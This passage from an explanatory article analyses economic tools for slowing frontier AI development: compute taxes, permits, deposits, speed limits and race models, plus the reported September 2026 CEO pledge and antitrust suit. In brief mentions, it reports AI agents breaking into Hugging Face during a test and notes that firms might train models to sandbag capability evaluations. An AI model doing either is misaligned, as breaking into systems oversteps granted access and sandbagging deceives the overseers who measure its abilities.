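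But this calculation assumes that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about catch-up think a hurried step is worse, since the developer has less time to test each model before building the next. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are right. A safer design would limit the pace after the pause as well as during it. Learn-then-replay does this, because the developer returns to the original schedule even though it has enough compute to go faster.

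Legal limits on AI are also hard to define, because they can miss new methods. A cap on training compute works only if dangerous models need a lot of compute, but better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed for a given ability. A limit can also become too strict over time. If governments in 2023 had permanently banned models more powerful than GPT-4, the ban would now cover every leading model, including many that companies use for routine work.

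One remedy is to measure what models can do. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score from many tests, some kept secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. A company might still train a model to score badly, though the project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and checking the company's research records. Another remedy is to let an agency adjust the limits, as Amodei's waiting period would. This keeps the rule up to date but gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for developers to know in advance what they may build.

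Amodei feels the harm of delay most personally in medicine, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A slowdown would delay some of those cures. Medical work with existing models could continue, and under minimum compute shares most chips would still serve customers. But if better models would save lives, some people would die because those models arrived late.

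About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would, as a rough estimate, lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of the people now alive. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 5 percent, the delay would have to remove about 7 percent of the risk. In Gan's model, a month of ordinary safety research removes slightly more than that. But if safety research does not reduce the risk, the delay would lead to the 30 million deaths without any benefit.

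## Taxes and caps when the danger is uncertain

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm other people, with factory smoke as one of his examples. Ideally, the tax on each extra unit of an activity equals that unit's expected harm. Officials set the tax, and firms decide how much of the activity to do.

With tradable permits, officials set the total amount of the activity and firms' trading sets the price. Suppose two developers each want to use 10 units of computing power, and the government issues 14 permits, seven to each. Developer A can give up six units at a loss of $100 million each, after which further cuts would cost it far more. Developer B would lose $300 million for every unit it gave up. If each gives up three units, they lose $1.2 billion together. If A instead sells three permits to B for $200 million each, A gives up six units and B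 keeps all 10. Total use is still 14 units, but the combined loss falls to $600 million, and each firm is $300 million better off than without the trade.

A tax of $200 million a unit would lead to the same cuts, unless officials had misjudged what the cuts cost. If A lost $250 million for each unit it cut, neither developer would cut anything under the tax, and together they would use 20 units. With permits they would still use 14, and the price of a permit would rise above $250 million.

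Trading permits makes sense only if a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. This is true of a ton of carbon dioxide but doubtful for computing power. Ten medium-sized models may be much less dangerous than one enormous model that took as much computing power to train as all ten combined, and permits would tend to go to whichever developer expected to profit most from the enormous one.

### Finding something to tax

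Nobody can directly measure the danger of an AI model, so a tax has to apply to something officials can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* compares several possible tax bases, mostly as ways to address data centers' electricity and water use.

| What officials would tax | Main gap or drawback | How a developer could pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) sold to customers | Misses the training of new models | Use its models internally instead of selling access |
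| Purchases of computing time at data centers | Misses computing that a firm does for itself | Build its own data centers |
| Electricity and water used by data centers | Also covers work unrelated to AI | Make its models more efficient |
| Profits above a normal level | Misses dangerous models that make no money | Report lower profits |

A tax on electricity works well against strain on power grids, which grows with electricity use, but poorly against catastrophic risk, because better algorithms can make models more dangerous without using more power.

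For the risks of very large models, the paper suggests taxing unusually high profits, though it acknowledges that this would not put a price on any particular harm. In the running example, a careless launch earns $10 billion and a careful one $8 billion. A 50 percent profit tax cuts these to $5 billion and $4 billion, so the developer still earns more by skipping the safety work. If officials instead charged a $3 billion levy and waived it for careful developers, the developer would earn $7 billion without the safety work and $8 billion with it. The paper considers such exemptions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warns that firms may learn to score well without reducing the risk.

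A tax can pay for oversight even if it doesn't change firms' decisions. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. A 1 percent tax on the $10 billion from a single launch would raise 10 times as much.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits to save energy and help small companies compete. They fear that a cap on training would damage research, so their permits would cover the computing that large firms use to serve customers but not the computing used for training. A developer could therefore train a much more dangerous model, or use it to automate research inside the company, without needing more permits.

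Officials would give each firm free permits in proportion to its recent computing multiplied by a benchmark for the energy each calculation should take. A firm that used less energy per calculation than the benchmark would have permits left to sell. But each firm's allowance would grow with its computing, so the total number of permits could rise as the industry grew unless officials tightened the benchmark quickly enough.

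Bornstein and Bedi prove that firms compute less under this system. In their model, using more computing, *x*, improves a firm's product by reducing its errors in proportion to 1/*x*ᵏ. Each unit of computing costs *a*, and the permit for it sells for *b*. Without permits the firm chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)),

and with them it chooses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the firm halves its computing. The number of permits the firm receives doesn't affect this choice, because it could sell any permit it uses for *b* instead. In a real market, a tighter cap would raise the permit price. The theorem takes that price as given, so its permits affect computing exactly as a tax of *b* would.

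Bornstein and Bedi also briefly suggest a refundable deposit, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk. A developer would pay in advance and get the money back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. In the running example, the deposit would have to exceed about $11 billion to make the safety work worthwhile. For strict liability to create the same incentive, the developer would need the same amount in assets, but it could spend those assets or move them to another company before an accident, which it cannot do with a deposit.

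### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Even if officials can measure the activity well, they must choose between setting its price with a tax and setting its quantity with a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for cases where firms know their own costs and officials do not.

Let *q* be the amount of computing that developers hold back from using, and let *q*₀ be the amount that looks best on officials' estimates. The marginal benefit of holding back is the harm that one more unit of restraint prevents. The marginal cost is the value that this unit gives up. Near *q*₀, Weitzman treats both as straight lines:

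marginal benefit = *m* + *B*″(*q* − *q*₀)

marginal cost = *m* + *u* + *C*″(*q* − *q*₀).

The lines share the starting value *m* because officials chose the point where they expected the benefit and cost of one more unit to be equal. *B*″ is negative, since the first units of restraint prevent the most harm, and *C*″ is positive, since each further unit costs more than the last. The term *u* is officials' error about the cost, with mean zero and variance σ².

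A cap keeps restraint at *q*₀ whatever the error *u*. Under a tax of *m* on each unit of computing, developers hold back until another unit of restraint would cost more than the tax. Setting marginal cost equal to *m* gives *q* − *q*₀ = −*u*/*C*″, so they hold back less than planned when restraint costs more than expected, and more than planned when it costs less.

The gain from using the tax is the area between the two lines from *q*₀ to the new *q*, which works out as *u*²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²). The average of *u*² is σ², so the expected advantage of the tax is

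σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

Suppose *C*″ is 2 and the error is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. Developers then overshoot or undershoot the target by one unit. In the table, *m* is 10, though any value gives the same net result.

| | Restraint costs 2 more than expected | Restraint costs 2 less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint under the tax, compared with the cap | 1 unit less | 1 unit more |
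| Cost to developers | Falls by 11 | Rises by 9 |
| Harm if *B*″ is −1 | Rises by 10.5 | Falls by 9.5 |
| Net gain from the tax if *B*″ is −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm if *B*″ is −6 | Rises by 13 | Falls by 7 |
| Net gain from the tax if *B*″ is −6 | −2 | −2 |

When *B*″ is −1, each unit of restraint prevents almost as much harm as the one before, so missing the target does little damage. The tax is better by 0.5 because it lets developers hold back more when restraint costs them less. When *B*″ is −6, missing the target does a lot of damage, and the cap is better by 2.

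This seems to favor caps for AI, because some of its dangers may rise steeply past a threshold. A model that falls just short of being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon might do little harm, while a slightly more capable one might enable an attack that kills millions. If officials know roughly where such a threshold lies, they should set a firm limit below it rather than rely on a tax to keep developers from crossing it.

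But officials seldom know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere within a wide range, each unit of computing in that range adds the same amount to the expected harm, so *B*″ is zero and the tax in the example is better by 1. The usual argument for a cap when harm rises steeply therefore depends on knowing where the steep rise begins.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The formula has no term for officials' uncertainty about the harm, because a surprise about the harm affects the tax and the cap equally as long as it is unrelated to developers' costs. With AI the two are probably related, because a model more capable than expected is likely to be both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers facing a tax would then hold back less when the danger was greater. The formula therefore needs another term, which subtracts the covariance of the surprises about harm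 and cost (a measure of how far they move together) divided by *C*″. In the example where the tax is better by 0.5, a covariance of 1 would cancel its advantage.

Weitzman's straight-line approximations are also accurate only when errors are small. They fit a gradual increase in pollution better than a loss of control over AI, where a small mistake in estimating capability could change the harm from nothing to trillions of dollars.

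The comparison also covers only a single decision, so it does not account for whether the harm could be undone later. A government can change a tax or a cap as it learns, but changing it helps only if the evidence arrives in time.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In their model, a disaster may never happen, and each year without one lowers the chance that one is still to come. For example, if the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 10 years on average to arrive, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 10 years without one.

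If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one and suffer the damage permanently. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and the others follow as the chance of disaster falls. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and accelerates.

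If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its misuse becomes more harmful as it improves, and its long-run benefits become so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. As its growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the best level of adoption falls toward zero. This result depends on modeling society as one household that lives forever, so it understates how much people alive today lose by waiting.

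The argument for waiting also depends on harm being hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back immediately, the expected loss from getting stuck would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. The planner in the model also knows how much damage each sector would suffer and how quickly years without harm should reassure people, but officials know neither of these things about AI.

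### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and studies a case where people discover harm only by using AI.

The model has two periods. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, a larger amount of damage. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. Full adoption is therefore certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

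Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If society cannot learn, adopting AI is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If it can learn, the best choice depends on whether it can reverse its decision.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best initial adoption if reversible | Best initial adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
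| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | 69% |
| 25% | Full | 50% |
| 35% | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None |

If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is no more than 39 percent, because it can accept a likely loss in the first period to learn what to do in the second. (The January 2024 draft has a misplaced minus sign that would make this limit 61 percent, but the model's payoffs give 39.) If adoption is irreversible, society should often adopt only partially, so that it has some chance of discovering the harm while part of the economy can still stay out.

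Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument also fits the dangers of companion chatbots for children. Those dangers became clear only after many children had used the chatbots, but Character.AI could still turn minors away at that point. The argument fails for a catastrophe that nobody could survive or stop, because the first evidence would be the catastrophe itself. It is also weaker for dangers that developers can find in their own tests. According to Apollo Research, the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in was one such danger.

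### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines a compromise in which a developer first releases its product to a limited number of people. A larger trial is more likely to reveal harm but exposes more people to it. For example, if a trial on a million people would certainly reveal the harm, one on 250,000 might have a 50 percent chance of doing so.

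Officials in this model do not know how dangerous each developer believes its product to be, whereas in Weitzman's model they do not know firms' costs. Developers are also generally more optimistic than society. In the running example, officials expect $2 billion of safety work to prevent $9 billion in harm. A developer that thinks the danger is a fifth as large as officials do expects the work to save it only $1.8 billion in damages, so it will skip the work even if it would certainly have to pay for any harm it causes.

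A tax set in advance is based on officials' estimate of the harm, so it avoids this problem when the developer decides on a full release. Officials who have seen the trial's results can leave a beneficial product untaxed and take all the revenue from a harmful one, which amounts to approving the first and banning the second.

The tax fails at the trial stage because optimistic developers expect good results, so they value a trial more than society does and run it on too many people. Officials could correct for this if they knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to pay less.

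The best policy in the model limits the size of the trial, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. The policy still works when limited liability protects developers from paying for large harms. Officials need to know what the product is worth to users, how much harm to expect, and how much a trial of a given size would reveal, but not what the developer believes.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare this policy to the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator created in 2015, in which firms try new services on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea.

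AI differs from these services in two ways. The model assumes that the harm from a trial depends on how many people take part, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. The model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm. A developer can shut down an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

### Speed limits that follow the evidence

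All these models assume that officials know how people learn about the danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that protects society when officials don't know what a developer will discover, or when. The developer in their model scales up a technology in steps that can't be undone, learns privately as it does so, and is more willing than society to continue.

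In one analysis, a tax proportional to scale can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. The problem arises under "weak optimism", when each step without an accident reassures the developer just enough to take another, though society would prefer to stop. The proposed remedy is a fixed entry fee and a hard limit on scale, with no further tax below the limit. Leaving the intermediate steps untaxed lets the developer respond fully to bad news, and if even an eager developer wants to stop, society should want to stop too.

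In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and cannot later scale it back. The developer gives the gains more weight relative to the harm than society does. It knows at least as much as the regulator and possibly much more.

The regulator sets each period's limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The developer may go up to that limit without paying anything, but no further. The limit rises after good news and can stay the same after bad news.

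The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the developer knows and however little it cares about harm (within the range the model allows). The developer may know nothing more than the regulator, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice. No rule can therefore guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit always does at least this well, because a developer that reaches the limit does exactly what the regulator would have done. A developer that stays below it must have a strong reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning more by waiting, and that reason would matter even more to society.

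The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A developer might stall or rush if it thought this would win it better terms later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. No replacement would, at any point, do at least as well in every case and better in some.

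Neither theorem shows that a speed limit is best on average. Suppose scaling up is worth 10 to society if the technology is beneficial and −20 if it is harmful. The regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful, so the expected value is −2 and the speed limit forbids scaling up. The regulator could instead allow it and charge a tax of 5. The developer would earn 10 before tax if the technology is beneficial, and would bear either a quarter or a twentieth of the harm if it is harmful. The developer may also have a private test that reveals whether the technology is harmful.

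| Developer | Value to society with the speed limit | Value to society with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bears a quarter of the harm, has no test | 0 | 0 |
| Bears a quarter of the harm, has a test | 0 | 6 |
| Bears a twentieth of the harm, has no test | 0 | −2 |
| Bears a twentieth of the harm, has a test | 0 | 6 |

The worst result is 0 with the speed limit and −2 with the tax. But if all four cases are equally likely, the average result is 2.5 with the tax and 0 with the speed limit. The tax does better when the developer has a test, because it lets the developer use what it knows to go ahead with a beneficial technology. A regulator that thought the harm could include human extinction might still give up that average gain for the better worst result.

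The guarantee protects against the regulator's ignorance about the developer, but not against its mistakes about the technology. If the regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent when it is really 40, it will calculate an expected value of 4, and the speed limit will allow a step that is actually worth −2. The regulator must also measure scale, though this is easier than measuring the danger, which Gan's risk ceiling would require. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition.

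Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cover safety research that can turn a harmful technology into a beneficial one. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee, and waiting becomes more valuable because it allows time to fix the technology as well as to learn about it. In June 2026, the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, they wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that the time for limits might still be some way off.

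The regulator's guarantee can only be as good as its own evidence. In the example, it can guarantee no more than 0 because it cannot tell a beneficial technology from a harmful one. If it had its own reliable test, it could raise the limit whenever the technology passed, and the guarantee would rise to 6.

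## How each kind of rule changes a race between developers

A developer that would be careful if it had no rivals may race because a rival does. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to race, and if only one races, it takes most of the market. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 6 each | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
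| Firm A races | A earns 8, B earns 2 | 3 each |

A earns more by racing no matter what B does: 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 3 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 3 each, although they would each earn 6 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't depend on harm to outsiders, so even firms that care only about profit can want a rule that binds them both.

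A charge on racing stops both firms from racing if it exceeds 2. At 2.5, racing earns 5.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a racing one, so being careful is better in both cases. Both firms then earn 6, and neither pays the charge. A charge between 1 and 2 stops only one firm, because racing is still better against a careful rival but worse against a racing one. If the charge is below 1, both firms race and pay it.

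A cap that makes racing impossible also leaves both firms with 6, and officials can set it without knowing how much racing is worth. If racing alone earned 12 instead of 8, a charge of 2.5 would no longer stop both firms, but an enforceable cap would. Officials could also reduce the prize by making a firm that raced alone hand 2.5 of its 8 to its rival. The firm would keep 5.5, and taking care would again be better whatever the rival did.

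These rules work much less well if they cover only one firm. A charge of 2.5 on A alone makes A careful, but B still races, so A earns 2 and B earns 8. That is 1 less for A and 5 more for B than with no rule. A therefore has good reason to oppose the rule or demand that it also cover B.

The payoffs may not follow this pattern. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the usual description and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. If racing is so dangerous that a lone racer expects a payoff of only 5 instead of 8, each firm prefers to be careful if the other is, but still races if it expects the other to race. Firms in this position need confidence that the other will be careful, rather than a charge.

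Some developers talk as if they were in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about a pause that every competitor would join. Hassabis thought he would support one. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since they also earn more when everyone is careful than when no one is.

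### More rivals, less safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race. Each team has an ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. When the enmity between teams, *e*, is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

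Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. Extra safety benefits a team only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. But each unit of safety also lowers its chance of winning by 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to the team than losing. Setting 1/*n* equal to *es*/*μ* gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With three teams, the chance is 67 percent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety.

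*Racing to the precipice* finds that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to stay in contention, which leaves a strong team less room to be careful. This gives some reason for caution about rules that make developers reveal how capable their models are, as opposed to how safe.

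In this model, a government could make the winner share its profits, which should reduce enmity. It could also limit the number of teams. Both changes would make careful teams less afraid of losing, without anyone having to measure directly how careful each team is.

Competition can speed up or slow down AI deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait for a rival to deploy first and reveal the technology's dangers. If every firm waits, too few enter the market, and a speed limit would not help.

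### Racing at a loss

A firm may race even if it would rather nobody won. Suppose the winner gains 10 from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, unless the AGI causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins, and each firm would lose 20 in one. The winner then expects −2, from a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. But a firm with one equally strong rival expects −5 if it races and −8 if it drops out, because the rival will build AGI anyway.

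In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that as the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

The effect of resources such as compute changes at the same point. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because developers spend some of them on safety. With few firms, a compute cap could therefore make AGI less safe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might instead limit the number of competitors and support the rest. The researchers also found merit in a public AI project that put safety first, since private rivals might respond by being more careful.

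Their model offers one explanation for why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A firm can want limits that apply to every firm because they would relieve the pressure to cut corners. The limits it proposes aren't necessarily the best ones for everyone else, and a policy that reduces the number of competitors benefits the firms that survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region" in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on that model, explains that the leader and the follower bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so this loss doesn't affect a firm's choice between moving first and moving second. Damages that only the responsible firm had to pay would affect that choice, so well-designed liability can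 still deter a launch, provided the firm puts up the money beforehand.

The matchmaker proposal would use part of the gains from the race to pay for safety research, so that developers learn sooner how to make AI safe. Participation would be voluntary, which is a weakness because a firm that expects to win has the most to lose by sharing.

### When a rule against carelessness does harm

Some models imply that regulators should not intervene in certain races. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. A careful developer pays for safety and moves at normal speed. A careless one moves *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also earns nothing for a round if inspectors catch it.

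In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If everyone is careful, each developer gets half the prize on average. If everyone is careless, they finish *s* times as fast but keep the prize with a probability of only 1 − *p*. Care is therefore better for the group if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so care spreads through the population only if

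*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers become careful without a rule. Between the thresholds, they race even though all would do better if everyone were careful, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, forcing them to be careful delays the prize, and that loss outweighs the gain in safety. Regulation helps over a wider range when there are more than two competitors.

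These results count only the developers' earnings. Suppose a careful race is worth 1 to a developer and *p* is 20 percent. A careless race is then worth 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so a rule that forces care appears to lose 0.2. But if each setback does more than 1 in harm to the public, the expected harm from carelessness is more than 0.2, and the rule is worthwhile. For catastrophic risks, that harm could be vastly larger. The warning against regulation is more convincing for products that mostly endanger the firms that make them.

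In a long race, earnings from each round matter more relative to the prize. If the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round, the prize averages 100 a round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round over a million. Careful developers do well in long races, where the chance that inspectors will catch a careless rival matters more than speed. Han and colleagues even found cases where weaker monitoring raised average earnings by allowing more risk.

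The length of a race also affects whether developers can enforce care themselves. Suppose the two firms in the opening table play repeatedly, and each promises to be careful until the other races. A firm that breaks the promise gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, so it will keep the promise if the chance of another round is at least 40 percent. But if the first firm to automate AI research wins outright, there may be no later round. Han and colleagues found that in short races, developers who copied their rival's last move held out against careless rivals no better than developers who were always careful. The copiers did better in long races with weak monitoring.

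### Cheaper safety can mean a faster race

A government could lower the cost of safety without changing the prize for winning the race, for instance by subsidizing compute for careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which developers split their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidizing a developer that is much more careful or productive than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more so can often be harmful.

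One possible reason is that a subsidy can bring rivals closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, suppose two fully hostile teams can see each other's ability. The trailing team will give up all its safety to win, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead if it is to stay ahead. A lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If a subsidy helps the trailing team close the gap to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent. If a larger subsidy puts that team 0.5 ahead, the chance falls to 50 percent. This shows why a small subsidy can have the opposite effect from a large one, though it doesn't explain every case in which Jensen and colleagues found harm.

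Developers may also respond to better safety methods by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition to the model of a safety deadline, with three companies racing through the 18-month period that carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance would fall to 32 percent at the same speed, but only to 44 percent once the companies speed up.

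Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. When every company must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the companies put the remaining 75 percent into making their AI more capable and leave none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates the shift away from customers, because it leaves revenue from them out of the companies' payoffs.

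### Limits on speed, for one firm or for all

Gan's model can be used to compare policies that act on different parts of the race. Every company devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, except in the row about safety.

| Change to the race | What it acts on | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, three companies race | – | 50% | 75% |
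| A head start improves the odds of winning half as much | Prize | 8% | 49% |
| Two companies instead of three | Number of rivals | 11% | 53% |
| All companies give 25% of compute to safety | Care | 75% | 54% |
| One company almost stops | Speed of one company | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common limit, with at most 12 months of delay | Speed of all companies | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit, with no deadline | Speed of all companies | 0.06% | 6% |

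A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Of this threshold, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize. If the companies decided together, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, because no company could gain the prize at another's expense.

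When one of the three companies slows almost to a stop, the others slow somewhat, but the effect is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it covered all three. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already have.

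Fear of losing the prize is the main factor partly because of how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their compute on capability research, which is more than impatience alone could explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common limit lowers that chance to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

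A more unusual rule would remove the contest by requiring every company to publish its findings about capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Any delay in publishing would restore some of the advantage of being first, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

### Stopping together

A common limit also requires each firm to know what the others are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep improving their technology until they stop for good. Progress by the leading firm may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but technology that has stopped advancing is safe.

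A firm keeps going as long as more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than it adds to the risk. In one example, a market's value grows at a rate *β* as a firm's technology improves, *γ* measures how strongly market share depends on being ahead, and the risk starts at *λ*₀ and grows at a rate *κ*. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond

(1/*κ*) ln((*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀).

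With *β* at 0.3, *κ* at 0.4 and *λ*₀ at 0.2, firms that gain no market share by being ahead stop at 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3 per period. If *γ* is 1, they can go as far as 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8. They still stop, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and want to stop too.

Delayed news makes this much harder. If a rival takes too long to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race until disaster. Faster monitoring shortens the delay, but when firms also doubt that their rival would ever stop, better monitoring can do harm before it helps.

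In the paper's example, two firms agree to stop on the same day, though each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is the kind of firm that would ever stop. Disaster is so likely if they continue that the agreement can still hold, provided that news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other firm. If news arrives faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so the agreement fails. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the other firm can follow soon enough.

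This assumes that stopping is permanent and removes the danger, whereas real pauses end. Fudenberg and Koh found that if existing models remain dangerous, a higher level of risk can prolong the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. Inspectors who report quickly are still likely to help developers that mostly trust one another. For developers that don't, a law requiring both to stop removes the temptation to wait and see.

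### The pledge of 12 September 2026

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the leaders of four rival developers publicly supported going slower within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's direction correct.

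These statements don't set a common speed or a penalty for exceeding it. With the payoffs in the opening table, they don't change what firms do, because each firm still earns more by racing. If a lone racer would earn only 5, the statements could be enough to prevent a race, as long as the firms believed one another.

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse to slow down alone even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, so refusing would not prove bad faith. Two firms could avoid that problem by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement could raise antitrust issues.

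According to Cheng's summary in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), Amodei's plan included an effort by companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on progress. Amodei wrote that some of the safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

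*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 18 September. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek triple damages and an order to stop. They rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. They also point out that no waiver existed and that Congress had passed no exemption.

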